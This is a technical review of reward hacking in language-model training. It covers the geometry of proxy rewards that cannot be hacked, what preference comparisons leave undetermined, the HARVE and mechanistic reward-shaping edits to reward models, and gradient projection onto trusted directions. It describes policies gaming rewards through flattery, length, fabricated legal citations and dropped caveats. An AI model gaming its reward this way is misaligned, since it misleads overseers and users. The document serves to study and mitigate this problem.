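The allowed policies all satisfy e · F = constant, so they lie on a slice through the space of visit counts. If some policy can exploit the error, arbitrarily small changes to the action probabilities can break this equation, so the slice contains no open set of the full policy space. A limit on the KL divergence, by contrast, still lets the policy move in every direction.

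The geometric proof of the theorem still works inside a slice, where it gives an exact condition for unhackability. A set of policies is relatively open if their visit counts can change by a small amount in every direction within the slice. If V is the space of those directions, a pair of rewards is unhackable on such a set if and only if their projections onto V are positive multiples of each other or at least one projection is zero.

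If a reward's projection is zero, that reward is trivial on the slice. If the two projections are positive multiples of each other, every displacement in V changes both values in the same direction. In all other cases, the displacement used in the theorem's proof raises one value and lowers the other.

Every useful slice therefore satisfies the orthogonality condition. If the projection of r onto V is c times the projection of u, then the error r − c·u is orthogonal to V. The only other safe slices are those on which the proxy or the true reward is constant.

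Sets that are not relatively open can behave differently. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three policies, where the true reward ranks A above B and B above C, while the proxy ranks A first and ties B and C. If the allowed set consists of A and all mixtures of B and C, the proxy is a non-trivial simplification of the true reward. Allowing mixtures of A and C as well would make the pair hackable. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy values are 1, 0 and 0. Choosing A a quarter of the time and C otherwise has a value of 0.25 under both rewards, so switching to it from B raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues say their account of infinite policy sets is incomplete.

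### An example with three features

Suppose that both rewards are linear in three features of an answer: correctness, length and flattery. The value of a policy then depends only on the average of each feature over its answers, and a displacement is a change in these averages. People want correct answers, dislike flattery and are indifferent to length, while the reward model gives some credit for all three:

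- true reward: (1, 0, −1)
- proxy: (1, 0.5, 0.5)
- error with c = 1: (0, 0.5, 1.5)

An allowed displacement must satisfy 0.5 × (change in length) + 1.5 × (change in flattery) = 0, so answers can become longer only if flattery falls by a third of the increase in length.

The displacement (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) meets this condition. It raises the proxy value by 0.2 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.30 and the true value by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30. The proxy mistakenly adds 0.15 for the extra length and subtracts 0.05 for the reduced flattery, for a net 0.10, which equals the credit people would give for less flattery.

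The restriction also rules out some improvements. For example, reducing flattery by 0.1 and changing nothing else would raise the true value by 0.1, but this change is ruled out because it is not orthogonal to the error. The restriction lowers the largest possible gain in true value per unit of displacement from 1.41 to 1.05.

### Projecting the reward or projecting the policy

Developers might prefer to correct the reward and leave the policy free. An obvious edit is to delete the weights on length and flattery, which turns the proxy into (1, 0, 0). The displacement (0.2, 0, 0.5) raises this edited proxy by 0.2 and lowers the true value by 0.3. The edit removes the credit for flattery but doesn't add the penalty that people want, so flattery can still rise as a side effect. For example, KL-regularised training on the edited proxy makes the reference policy's correct answers more likely.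 If those answers also tend to be more flattering, the trained policy will flatter more.

Removing the proxy's component along the error does not solve the problem either. This projection subtracts 0.4 times the error from the proxy and gives (1, 0.3, −0.1). Projecting the true reward gives the same vector, as the exact condition requires when c = 1. But the projected proxy still differs from the true reward, (1, 0, −1), and a policy that can move freely can exploit the difference.

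| Change in (correctness, length, flattery) | Original proxy | Edited proxy (1, 0, 0) | Projected proxy (1, 0.3, −0.1) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3, −0.1), allowed | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.5), not allowed | +0.45 | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.30 |

Projecting the reward stops the score from responding to movement along the chosen direction, but the policy can still move that way. Only projecting the policy, which prevents this movement, makes the proxy and the true reward agree about every change the policy can still make. Projecting the reward as well would add nothing, because the original and projected proxies assign the same changes in value to the allowed displacements.

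If developers knew the error exactly, they could subtract it and train on the true reward without restricting the policy. The restriction is more useful when they know the error's direction but not its size. Suppose they know only that the error is some multiple of (0, 1, 3). With c = 1, the true reward could be (1, 0.5 − t, 0.5 − 3t) for any number t. Developers would need the right value of t to correct the reward, but not to restrict the policy to displacements orthogonal to (0, 1, 3), because any such displacement has the same value under every possible true reward.

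Training on a projected reward might keep the policy inside the slice for a while. If a policy could adjust the three features independently, gradient ascent on (1, 0.3, −0.1) would move along that same vector, which is an allowed displacement. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains why the policy can later leave the slice. The visit counts of all policies form a solid with flat faces, and steepest ascent follows a straight line until it reaches a face, for instance when some action's probability reaches zero. It then continues along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. If the only way forward were along (0.2, 0, 0.5), moving that way would raise the projected proxy but violate the restriction on the policy.

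*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found, in experiments on small simulated environments with about 30,400 data points, that in 19.3 percent of cases the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The pairs of rewards were randomly generated, so the figure is not an estimate for language models.

### Weaker guarantees when the error's direction is unknown

A one-sided rule allows more movement. It requires only that the total error not increase, so e · d ≤ 0, where d is the displacement from the reference policy at the start of training. Any allowed policy with a higher proxy value than the reference policy then also has a higher true value, because u · d = (r · d − e · d)/c. The rule no longer guarantees that the proxy ranks the allowed policies correctly against each other. For example, a displacement of (0.2, 0, −0.1) raises the proxy by 0.15 and the true value by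 0.30, while (0.2, 0, 0) raises both by 0.20. The proxy ranks the second policy higher even though people prefer the first, but both are better than the reference policy.

This is close to Laidlaw and colleagues' (2024) definition of reward hacking. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy and call it hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true value than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that the proxies it repairs with feedback are not hackable under this definition.

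Applying the one-sided rule still requires knowing e. Developers who know only how closely the proxy resembles the true reward can't tell which direction to avoid, so they have to be wary of every direction except the proxy's own. Suppose they know that the angle between the projected proxy and the projected true reward is at most θ. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proves that a displacement is then guaranteed not to lower the true value exactly when it lies within 90° − θ of the proxy. These displacements form a cone, which gets narrower as the proxy gets worse. In the three-feature example, θ is about 73°, so only displacements within about 17° of the proxy are guaranteed to be safe. The displacement (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) is at 49°, so it falls outside the cone, although someone who knew e could tell that it is safe.

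The same paper turns this result into a rule for stopping training early. In its experiments, the rule prevented every decline in true reward, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. If the assumed θ is too small, the rule may provide no protection.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives a similar trade-off from a known correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy. The true reward is then ρ times the proxy plus an unknown remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If p is the new policy's expected proxy reward and χ² is the average squared relative change in how often each response occurs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

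true improvement ≥ ρp − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − p²)

The last factor measures how much the policy has moved in ways that did not contribute to the proxy. With ρ = 0.8 and p = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 if that factor is 0, and 0.2 if it is 1. If it is 1.5, the bound is −0.1 and no longer guarantees any improvement. Training on this bound penalises unnecessary movement in all directions, whereas the orthogonality condition only rules out movement in one direction.

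### What comparisons leave undetermined

Developers have to separate the error from the true reward to find the safe subspace, but the data used to train reward models may not allow this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* examines which reward functions would produce the same data, even if the data were unlimited. If several would, the reward is only partially identifiable.

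How much comparisons reveal about the reward function depends on the annotators' mistakes. If annotators always choose the answer with the higher reward, rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1 for a poor, an adequate and an excellent answer lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. Yet only under the second reward function is an adequate answer better than an even chance of a poor or an excellent one. If annotators instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they choose the adequate answer over the poor one 60 percent of the time under the first reward function and 71 percent under the second. Noisy choices can therefore reveal more than perfect ones, because the error rate depends on the size of the difference in reward. Asking annotators to compare gambles directly would also distinguish the two reward functions.

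*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* shows that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories, with a known noise level, determine the reward except for its values on transitions that no policy can reach and a shaping term whose potential is the same in every starting state. Neither affects the ranking of policies. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, a harmless offset that depends only on the prompt also remains unknown.

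These results assume that the annotators' choices follow the true reward. If the annotators enjoy flattery and choose according to (1, 0.5, 0.5), unlimited comparisons will recover (1, 0.5, 0.5). The data are then equally consistent with a perfect proxy and with one whose error is (0, 0.5, 1.5), and more comparisons from the same annotators won't distinguish the two. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* lists both this assumption and the assumption of unlimited data among its limitations.

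A limited choice of pairs causes another kind of ambiguity. Suppose that in every compared pair, the two answers are equally flattering, and the more correct one is longer by two units for each extra unit of correctness. The data then determine only the reward for the combination (1, 2, 0). The weights (1, 0, −1) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) both give this combination a reward of 1, so they predict every choice equally well. They differ by (1, −0.5, −1.5), which is orthogonal to (1, 2, 0).

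More generally, if the reward is linear in the features, the part of the reward that comparisons cannot determine is orthogonal to every difference between compared responses. A policy that moves only along combinations of those differences is safe from errors in that part. In the example, the policy could gain two units of length for each unit of correctness, but could not gain length alone. These combinations form a subspace that developers can compute from the data without knowing the error. Staying within it does not protect against the annotators' own biases, which also affect the compared differences.

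Features in real data are usually correlated, but not perfectly. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward under the audit distribution does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are given. They note that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are causally irrelevant. They also use linear regression to estimate how much a reward model relies on each feature, and the coefficients generally change when the distribution of responses changes. An error direction estimated on an audit set may therefore be wrong for the optimised policy's responses.

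### What further information could identify the error

Developers can break the link between the features by editing the responses, for instance by padding an answer without changing its correctness or flattery. In the three-feature example, dividing the resulting change in score by the change in length gives 0.5, the proxy's weight on length. To find the true weight, developers also need a trustworthy judgement of whether the padded answer is any better.

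Data from several environments can help for a different reason. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* proves that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity about the reward if neither determines everything that the other does. Most of the sources it examines have similar ambiguities within one environment, so it suggests varying the environment. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 2 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, so an expert's behaviour in this environment cannot distinguish them. If the first outcome becomes certain in a second environment, the action is worth 2 under one reward function and 1 under the other, so the expert may behave differently there. For the same reason, a reward learned from the first environment alone can be almost arbitrary wherever the effects of actions have changed. Comparisons of complete trajectories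 avoid this ambiguity because they show which outcome occurred, but they give no information about outcomes that were impossible in the first environment.

Trusted labels address the annotators' biases directly, and they can show that a slice is safe without identifying the whole error. Suppose reliable experts measure how two changes in the three-feature example affect the true reward. Adding one unit of correctness raises both the proxy and the true reward by 1. Adding three units of length and removing one unit of flattery also raises both by 1. Because both rewards are linear, they agree on every combination of these two changes, and therefore on the whole two-dimensional slice that the changes span.

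The ratio of proxy gain to true gain must be the same for both measurements. If it were 1 for one change and 1.1 for the other, the exact condition would fail and small reversals would be possible. With noisy labels, developers can therefore show at best that any reversals are small. The certificate also covers only the features in the example. If the policy could raise its score through a fourth feature, such as unwarranted confidence, developers would not see this from the two measurements.

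## The case for removing exploited directions from the reward model

To show that a policy can safely move in some direction, developers need trusted labels for every feature it could exploit. They usually have less, such as a few dozen answers that a reward model scored too highly. They can use these answers to estimate a direction in hidden-state space and reduce the reward head's weight along it. This edit changes only the score, so a policy can still move along the direction, but it should gain less reward by doing so.

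In March 2026, Fein and colleagues published mechanistic reward shaping, which removes exploited directions from the hidden states. In June, Liu and colleagues published HARVE, which removes them from the reward head instead. For a linear reward head the two edits are equivalent, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose the directions.

### Two earlier corrections

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two heads, one for length and one for quality, and trains both on ordinary human comparisons. A term in the training loss separates the two signals, and developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning. To use the method, developers have to train a new reward model and name the unwanted feature in advance.

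A second approach leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a penalty from its score. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to recognise answers that defer to the user's opinion. They then used the reward

R̂ = R − λS

where R is the original score, S is the probe's output and λ sets the size of the penalty. They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original score across 32 answers to the same prompt.

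Papadatos and Freedman tested the penalty by asking a language model for feedback on 300 poems and mentioning that the user liked or disliked each one. Best-of-n selection with the original reward model made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion as n rose to 32, but with the penalty the dependence fell. They warn that probes can be brittle, and they did not train a policy on the new reward.

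If the probe reads the same hidden state as the reward head, the penalised reward is also a linear head, with weights w − λs, where w is the original head's weight vector, s is the probe's, and λ is the penalty strength. The correction λs is the same size however strongly the original head favoured sycophancy, whereas a projection removes some multiple of the head's weight along the direction, so its correction scales with that weight.

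### How HARVE edits the reward head

HARVE uses pairs of answers to the same question. The good answer is substantively correct, while the hacked answer has roughly the same length, structure and tone but contains one flaw that a reward model might overlook or even reward. In one pair, a tenant who has withheld rent asks how to fight an eviction. Both answers describe the main defences, but the hacked answer adds legal citations that are fabricated or do not support the point.

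The procedure has five steps:

1. Score the training pairs with the original reward model. Select the three or four kinds of flaw for which it chooses the good answer least often. These are the target patterns.
2. Within each target pattern, keep only the pairs in which the hacked answer scores higher. Liu and colleagues call these the fooled pairs.
3. In each fooled pair, subtract the good answer's last hidden state from the hacked answer's. Average the differences within each pattern to get one direction per pattern, v₁, v₂ and so on.
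4. Apply singular value decomposition to these directions. This produces perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the hacking subspace, and from them a projection P, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace.
5. Replace the reward head w with w_new = w − αPw, where α is the strength of the edit.

The procedure uses no gradient updates and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The hacking subspace has at most four dimensions, at most one per target pattern. The reward heads in the experiments have between 1,024 and 6,144 weights, so nearly all directions keep their original effect on the score.

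The estimates rest on very few examples. The training set has 157 pairs, about 20 for each pattern. On average, nine of those 20 were fooled pairs, and four of the 31 directions came from only three pairs each. For example, the largest model's direction for unnecessary legal jargon came from three pairs, in a space of 6,144 dimensions. An average over three pairs will contain much that is specific to those three questions.

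Liu and colleagues defend using fooled pairs by comparing the directions with the reward head. They measure the cosine between them, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average cosine was −0.05 over all training pairs and 0.24 over the fooled pairs. They conclude that fooled pairs better isolate what the reward model actually rewards.

However, selecting only pairs in which the hacked answer scores higher guarantees a positive cosine with w. With a linear head, w · (h_hacked − h_good) equals the hacked answer's lead in score. If four hacked answers have leads of 3, 1, −2 and −4, their average lead is −0.5. Keeping only the two with positive leads raises the average to 2, even if the four pairs have nothing else in common. The cosine therefore can't show that the direction will generalise. Testing that requires held-out pairs.

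### Results on RewardHackBench

Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench for this purpose. It has 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns. Eight patterns, with 784 pairs, concern legal questions:

- made-up sources
- unnecessary legal jargon
- irrelevant extra citations
- a missing element of a legal test
- a reversed burden of proof
- reasoning bent towards the outcome the user wants
- disclaimers in place of an answer
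- missing caveats such as "likely" or "generally"

The other five patterns come from LLMBar, an existing benchmark, and include confident factual errors and fluent answers to a slightly different question. Liu and colleagues used 157 legal pairs to estimate directions, 79 to choose α, and the remaining 967 pairs for testing.

The tests covered eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Before editing, the models on average chose the good answer in 62 percent of the pairs in their target patterns and 90 percent of the other pairs. Missing legal elements and missing caveats were target patterns for all eight. GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred the answer without caveats in all 20 training pairs.

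Liu and colleagues report that HARVE raised the rate on target patterns by an average of 21.1 percentage points, with gains of 10.5 to 32.3 points for individual models, and that all eight models also gained on non-target patterns. But in their table of full results, the simple average of the gains on target patterns is about 24 points, and three models do worse on non-target patterns. A different weighting could explain the difference in averages but not the losses. In a separate experiment that removed the hacking directions, all eight models did improve on non-target patterns, by 0.7 to 4.0 points. The gains on target patterns are large in every version of the results, but the effect on other patterns is small and could be positive or negative.

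Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned each reward model on the same 157 pairs, mixed with either 471 or 785 general preference pairs. HARVE's average gain on target patterns was 13.7 points larger than that of the better fine-tuned version, though fine-tuning sometimes did better on individual non-target patterns. The fine-tuning was light. It trained small added matrices with the reward head frozen, and made three passes through the data in batches of 16, or fewer than 180 updates. The comparison supports using HARVE when data is very limited, but a longer run or a trainable head might narrow the gap.

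Liu and colleagues checked for side effects with RM-Bench, which tests reward models on chat, code, mathematics and safety. The edited models generally did as well as before or better, and RM-Mistral-7B gained 20.65 points. Liu and colleagues describe these results as out of sample, but they also say they chose the edit strength α to preserve performance on RM-Bench. The results therefore show that some edit strength works on both benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence about a benchmark that wasn't used to choose α.

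### Style and the rest of the direction

A hacking direction might just be a style direction. To test this, Liu and colleagues took good answers from non-target patterns and subtracted the average hidden state of the shortest quarter from that of the longest quarter. The resulting style direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the hacking directions. Its correlation with the difference in token count between hacked and good answers was only 0.20, so they interpret the style direction as a broader mixture of elaboration, polish and confidence.

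The correlation is low partly because the benchmark matches the lengths of the two answers. For most models, for example, the answers differ by at most five tokens in around 80 percent or more of the missing-caveat pairs, so there is little variation in length to correlate with anything. For made-up sources, the hacked answers were about 36 to 44 tokens longer, and the correlation was 0.60 in one model and 0.74 in another.

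Liu and colleagues then split each hacking direction into a part along the style direction and a part perpendicular to it. Removing the style direction from the reward head lowered the rate on target patterns by an average of 0.8 points. Removing the perpendicular part raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole hacking direction raised it by 16.7. Because 16.7 exceeds the sum of the other two changes, they conclude that hacking arises from interacting directions.

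A linear head can produce this result without any interaction. Suppose a hacked answer gets 0.6 points from style and 0.4 from the perpendicular part, and loses 0.2 because it is less correct, so it leads the good answer by 0.8. Removing the style part leaves a lead of 0.2, and removing the perpendicular part leaves a lead of 0.4, so neither edit changes which answer wins. Removing both leaves the hacked answer 0.2 points behind. The contributions to the score add up, but the benchmark measures only which answer scores higher.

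The results for the smaller InternLM2 model, with 1.8 billion parameters, show how much the exact direction matters. Its hacking directions had an average cosine of 0.65 with the style direction, which is high for vectors with 2,048 components. Yet removing the hacking directions raised its rate on target patterns by 19.6 points, while removing the style direction lowered it by 15.4. Removing the style direction also lowered the rate on non-target patterns by 11.2 points, so that direction appears to carry information that the model uses elsewhere.

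### What the strength of the edit means

To see what α does, split the original head into Pw, the part inside the hacking subspace, and w − Pw, the part outside it. The edited head is

w_new = (w − Pw) + (1 − α)Pw

For any direction v in the subspace, the effect on the score is therefore

w_new · v = (1 − α)(w · v)

With α = 0.5, moving along v has half its original effect on the score. With α = 1, it has no effect, so the score is constant throughout the subspace. Above 1, the effect reverses, so movements that used to raise the score now lower it, and vice versa.

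Liu and colleagues selected a separate α for each reward model, all between 1.10 and 2.50. At 1.10, the edited head penalises the hacking directions a tenth as strongly as the original head rewarded them. At 2.50, it penalises them one and a half times as strongly. None of the published edits therefore makes the score invariant along the directions it targets.

The choice of fooled pairs helps explain why values of α above 1 perform better. Each vₖ is the average difference between the hacked and good answers in the fooled pairs of one pattern, so w · vₖ is the hacked answers' average lead. If the singular value decomposition keeps all the directions, the edit multiplies this average by 1 − α. An average lead of 2 points becomes 0 when α = 1, but some hacked answers will still be ahead unless every lead becomes exactly 0. When α = 1.5, the average becomes −1 and more of the good answers win.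 Choosing α by the number of good answers that win therefore favours a penalty over invariance.

Whether the penalty is harmful depends on what the direction contains. Suppose a reward head gives correctness and confident tone a weight of 2 each, while people care only about correctness. The average hacked answer has 0.6 units less correctness and 0.8 units more confidence than the good answer, so its reward is 0.4 higher. The table compares removing this hacked-minus-good direction with removing the direction for tone alone.

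| Direction removed | α | Weights on (correctness, tone) | Hacked answer's lead | Gain from one unit of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (2, 2) | +0.4 | +2 |
| Hacked minus good | 1 | (2.24, 1.68) | 0 | +1.68 |
| Hacked minus good | 2 | (2.48, 1.36) | −0.4 | +1.36 |
| Tone alone | 1 | (2, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |
| Tone alone | 2 | (2, −2) | −2.8 | −2 |

Removing the hacked-minus-good direction changes how much the policy gains by trading correctness for a confident tone, but a confident tone still raises the score. An answer that loses 0.5 units of correctness and gains 0.8 units of confidence still scores 0.22 points higher with α = 1, but scores 0.15 points lower with α = 2. In this case, the stronger edit (α = 2) also protects against trades that differ slightly from the average one. The opposite change is harmless because it makes the answer more correct.

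With the direction for tone alone, α = 2 creates a new exploit. The edited head rewards hesitant language, so an answer that becomes 0.5 units less correct and 0.8 units less confident gains 0.6 points. Under the original head, the same change would lose 2.6 points.

HARVE's directions probably lie between these two cases, because they come from answers that are worse as well as more polished. The clearest worry is missing caveats, which was a target pattern for all eight models, because moving in the opposite direction means adding caveats. RewardHackBench includes answers that replace substance with disclaimers, but it doesn't otherwise test whether an edited model overrates good answers padded with unnecessary qualifications.

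### Projecting the hidden states

Fein and colleagues estimate their other directions as they do the length direction, from examples that differ in one named feature. For expressions of uncertainty, they compare "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer. They scale each direction p to length 1. Before the reward head computes the score, they replace the hidden state h with

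h_null = h − α[(p₁ · h)p₁ + (p₂ · h)p₂ + …]

They use α = 1 in every experiment except one on stated confidence.

The formula works only if the directions are perpendicular, since otherwise it would subtract their shared part twice. For example, if p₁ = (1, 0) and p₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the two directions span the whole plane, so removing both from h = (1, 1) should leave (0, 0), but the formula gives (−0.84, −0.12). Fein and colleagues avoid this with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each new direction its components along the earlier ones and rescales what remains. Here it replaces p₂ with (0, 1), and the formula then gives (0, 0).

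With perpendicular directions, the edit is h − αPh, where P is again the projection onto their span. The new score is

w · (h − αPh) = w · h − α(w · Ph) = (w − αPw) · h

The last step works because P is symmetric, so w · Ph = Pw · h. The right-hand side is HARVE's edit. With the same directions and the same α, each answer gets the same score whether the edit is made to the hidden state or the reward head. Gram–Schmidt and singular value decomposition also give the same P, as long as neither discards a direction. The equivalence fails if the head has its own hidden layer, because the projected state then passes through a nonlinear function before it becomes a score.

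The methods differ mainly in their examples. HARVE's fooled pairs combine a flaw with whatever made the flawed answer score well, and selecting pairs this way ensures that the head originally rewarded each direction. Fein and colleagues try to hold correctness fixed and estimate a direction without looking at the reward model's errors, so their method can remove a preference either for or against a feature. Their method also requires someone to suspect the feature first, whereas HARVE can start from bad answers without a theory of why they scored well.

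### Length, uncertainty and position

Fein and colleagues evaluated the length edit with the mathematics test on which several newer reward models penalised verbose answers. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-based | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
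| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The AllenAI model had penalised verbose answers heavily, and the edit closed most of the accuracy gap between verbose and concise answers without reducing accuracy on concise ones. The older DeBERTa-based model had seemed accurate on verbose answers only because it favoured length. After the edit, it did no better than chance on either kind.

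The effect on other text is less clear. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, the same edit reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa-based model but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model. The increase is consistent with removing a penalty on verbosity, but whether it is an improvement depends on how much better the longer answers are.

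Expressions of uncertainty had a larger effect. Adding one to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and the edit reduced this penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. On mathematics questions, Skywork's Llama-based model chose an uncertain correct answer over a direct wrong one 26.5 percent of the time before the edit and 68.1 percent after it.

The edit also removed some useful information, because a single direction cannot isolate the unjustified part of a preference. When a reward model can identify the correct answer, Fein and colleagues want it to prefer the direct version to the uncertain one. On the mathematics questions it could answer, Skywork's Llama-based model did this 100 percent of the time before the edit and 59.9 percent afterwards.

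The experiment on stated confidence shows the same problem as α varies. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured whether the reward model preferred higher confidence when the answer was correct. With α = 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3-8B model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for its Llama-based model. With α = 1.5, it was at most 0.06 in all five models. Penalising the directions this strongly removed nearly all the useful signal, although HARVE's best results came from values of α in this range.

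All five models showed some position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in a list of options. On mathematics questions, the edit reduced the standard deviation of the DeBERTa-based model's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. The newer models improved less or not at all.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent after the length edit and did not change after the uncertainty edit. Fein and colleagues count a loss of less than 5 points as acceptable, a margin matched to the spread among the leading models. The margin is fairly generous, since a model could lose several places on the leaderboard and still pass. Most losses were much smaller than 5 points, and the largest was 2.3.

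Fein and colleagues also used the edited models to choose the best of 64 answers. On mathematics problems, average accuracy across the five models rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, almost entirely because the DeBERTa-based model improved from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. On the AlpacaEval prompts, four of the five models had length-controlled win rates above 50 percent against their unedited versions. For this test, the researchers estimated new length directions from other AlpacaEval prompts, so the result does not show that a direction learned from mathematics works on open-ended requests. They also cite work by Lamparth and colleagues on how correcting one feature can redirect a bias instead of removing it.

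### Why sycophancy resists the edit

Agreement with the user is harder to remove, because it is sometimes correct. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and estimated a direction by comparing answers that agreed with the suggestion with those that did not. They then measured agreement in two situations. Agreement was harmful when the reward model could identify the right answer without the suggestion and the user suggested a wrong one. It was helpful when the reward model was wrong without the suggestion and the user suggested the right answer.

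Removing the direction usually reduced acceptance of both wrong and helpful suggestions. On BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, Skywork's Qwen3-8B model accepted wrong suggestions 36.5 percent of the time before the edit and 16.0 percent afterwards, while its acceptance of helpful suggestions fell from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. On mathematics questions, however, the AllenAI model's acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent, while its acceptance of helpful ones fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

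A linear head adds the same amount to the score for each unit of movement along the agreement direction, whether or not the user is right, so removing that direction takes away the same amount in both cases. To penalise only harmful agreement, the head would need a separate direction in the hidden state that distinguishes it from helpful agreement.

Fein and colleagues looked for such a direction by training a linear classifier on the hidden states. They measured its success by the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was between 0.49 and 0.77 for the two kinds of agreement, and between 0.84 and 1.00 for concise and verbose answers. Removing one direction lowered the probability for length to between about 0.51 and 0.77, so a single direction captured most of the feature in most models. Length apparently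 occupies several directions in Skywork's smallest model, where the probability fell only to about 0.77.

Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a linear penalty, but they measured it in feedback on poems. Such feedback has no correct answer, so a loss of helpful agreement would not show up in the results.

### Cost, access and the missing training run

These edits are practical because they are small, need little data, and are easy to undo. HARVE changes a few thousand numbers in a model with up to 20 billion parameters, and it estimates them from 21 to 48 fooled pairs per model. A developer can apply the edit to a finished reward model and keep the old head in case the edit fails. Fein and colleagues point out that a correction inside the reward model works wherever developers use its scores, including best-of-n selection and data filtering, without changing the policy's training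 algorithm.

The edit is also easy to inspect. It changes the score of an answer by exactly −α(w · Ph), so developers can compute this change for a large set of answers and read the ones whose scores change most. If many good answers lose points, the direction probably contains something useful. Fine-tuning has no comparably simple formula for the change in score, because it can change the hidden states themselves.

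HARVE needs access to the hidden states and the reward head, which rules out closed reward models and language models that judge answers in writing. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that its success may depend on how well the examples cover the possible flaws. Their most important stated limit is that they tested only the reward models, without training a policy on an edited model or using one for best-of-n selection. The gains on RewardHackBench show that edited models rank fixed pairs of answers better, but those pairs do not include the answers a policy would produce to raise the edited score.

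A training experiment would also have to control for the scale of the scores. When Fein and colleagues removed the length, position and uncertainty directions together from Skywork's Qwen3-8B reward model, the average gap between its scores for good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 fell from 10.7 to 5.5 points, although its accuracy stayed at 85.4 percent. With the same KL penalty β, a policy trained on these smaller differences would stay closer to the reference policy and might exploit the reward less for that reason alone. A fair comparison would train policies on the original and edited rewards at several values of β, then compare their true reward at equal KL divergence from the reference policy.

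## The case for constraining the policy instead

Editing a reward model removes only the incentives that developers have found. Training on the edited reward can still change the policy in any way, including ways that exploit errors nobody has looked for. Developers can instead keep the flawed reward and limit how training changes the policy. Researchers have tried limits on the policy's weights, on how often it visits each state and on its internal activations.

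### Restricting weight updates to trusted directions

In May 2026, Deng and colleagues proposed trusted-direction gradient alignment, which restricts weight updates to a subspace estimated from clean data (training examples without a loophole). They call their workshop paper a preliminary study.

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. A weight matrix W turns an incoming vector h into Wh, so if training changes the matrix by ΔW, its output changes by ΔW h. Singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts, ordered by size:

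ΔW h = σ₁(v₁ · h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · h)u₂ + …

Each part measures how strongly an input pattern vᵢ is present in h and adds an output direction uᵢ in proportion, scaled by the singular value σᵢ. Deng and colleagues build on a finding by Cai and colleagues (2026) that the largest part accounts for much of what a language model gains from reinforcement learning and changes along a nearly straight path.

The method has three steps:

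1. Train the model briefly on clean data with ordinary supervised learning, and compute ΔW for each weight matrix.
2. Keep the first K output directions, u₁ to u_K. These span the trusted subspace, and K is its rank.
3. During reinforcement learning, compute the gradient G for each matrix as usual, then replace it with α₁u₁u₁ᵀG + … + α_K u_K u_KᵀG, where αᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σ_K).

Suppose K is 2 and the singular values are 3 and 1, so the weights α are 0.75 and 0.25. If a gradient column has components of 4 along u₁, 4 along u₂ and 10 outside the subspace, those components become 3, 1 and 0.

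This projection limits what a layer can add to its output, but it leaves the input patterns that trigger the addition unconstrained. A layer could still learn to produce a trusted output whenever the prompt contains a loophole. The projection also acts on weights, so it does not enforce the orthogonality condition on visit counts.

### Drift and delayed hacking

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 24,379 mathematics problems. They planted a loophole in the prompts that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem, and measured the true reward on prompts without the loophole.

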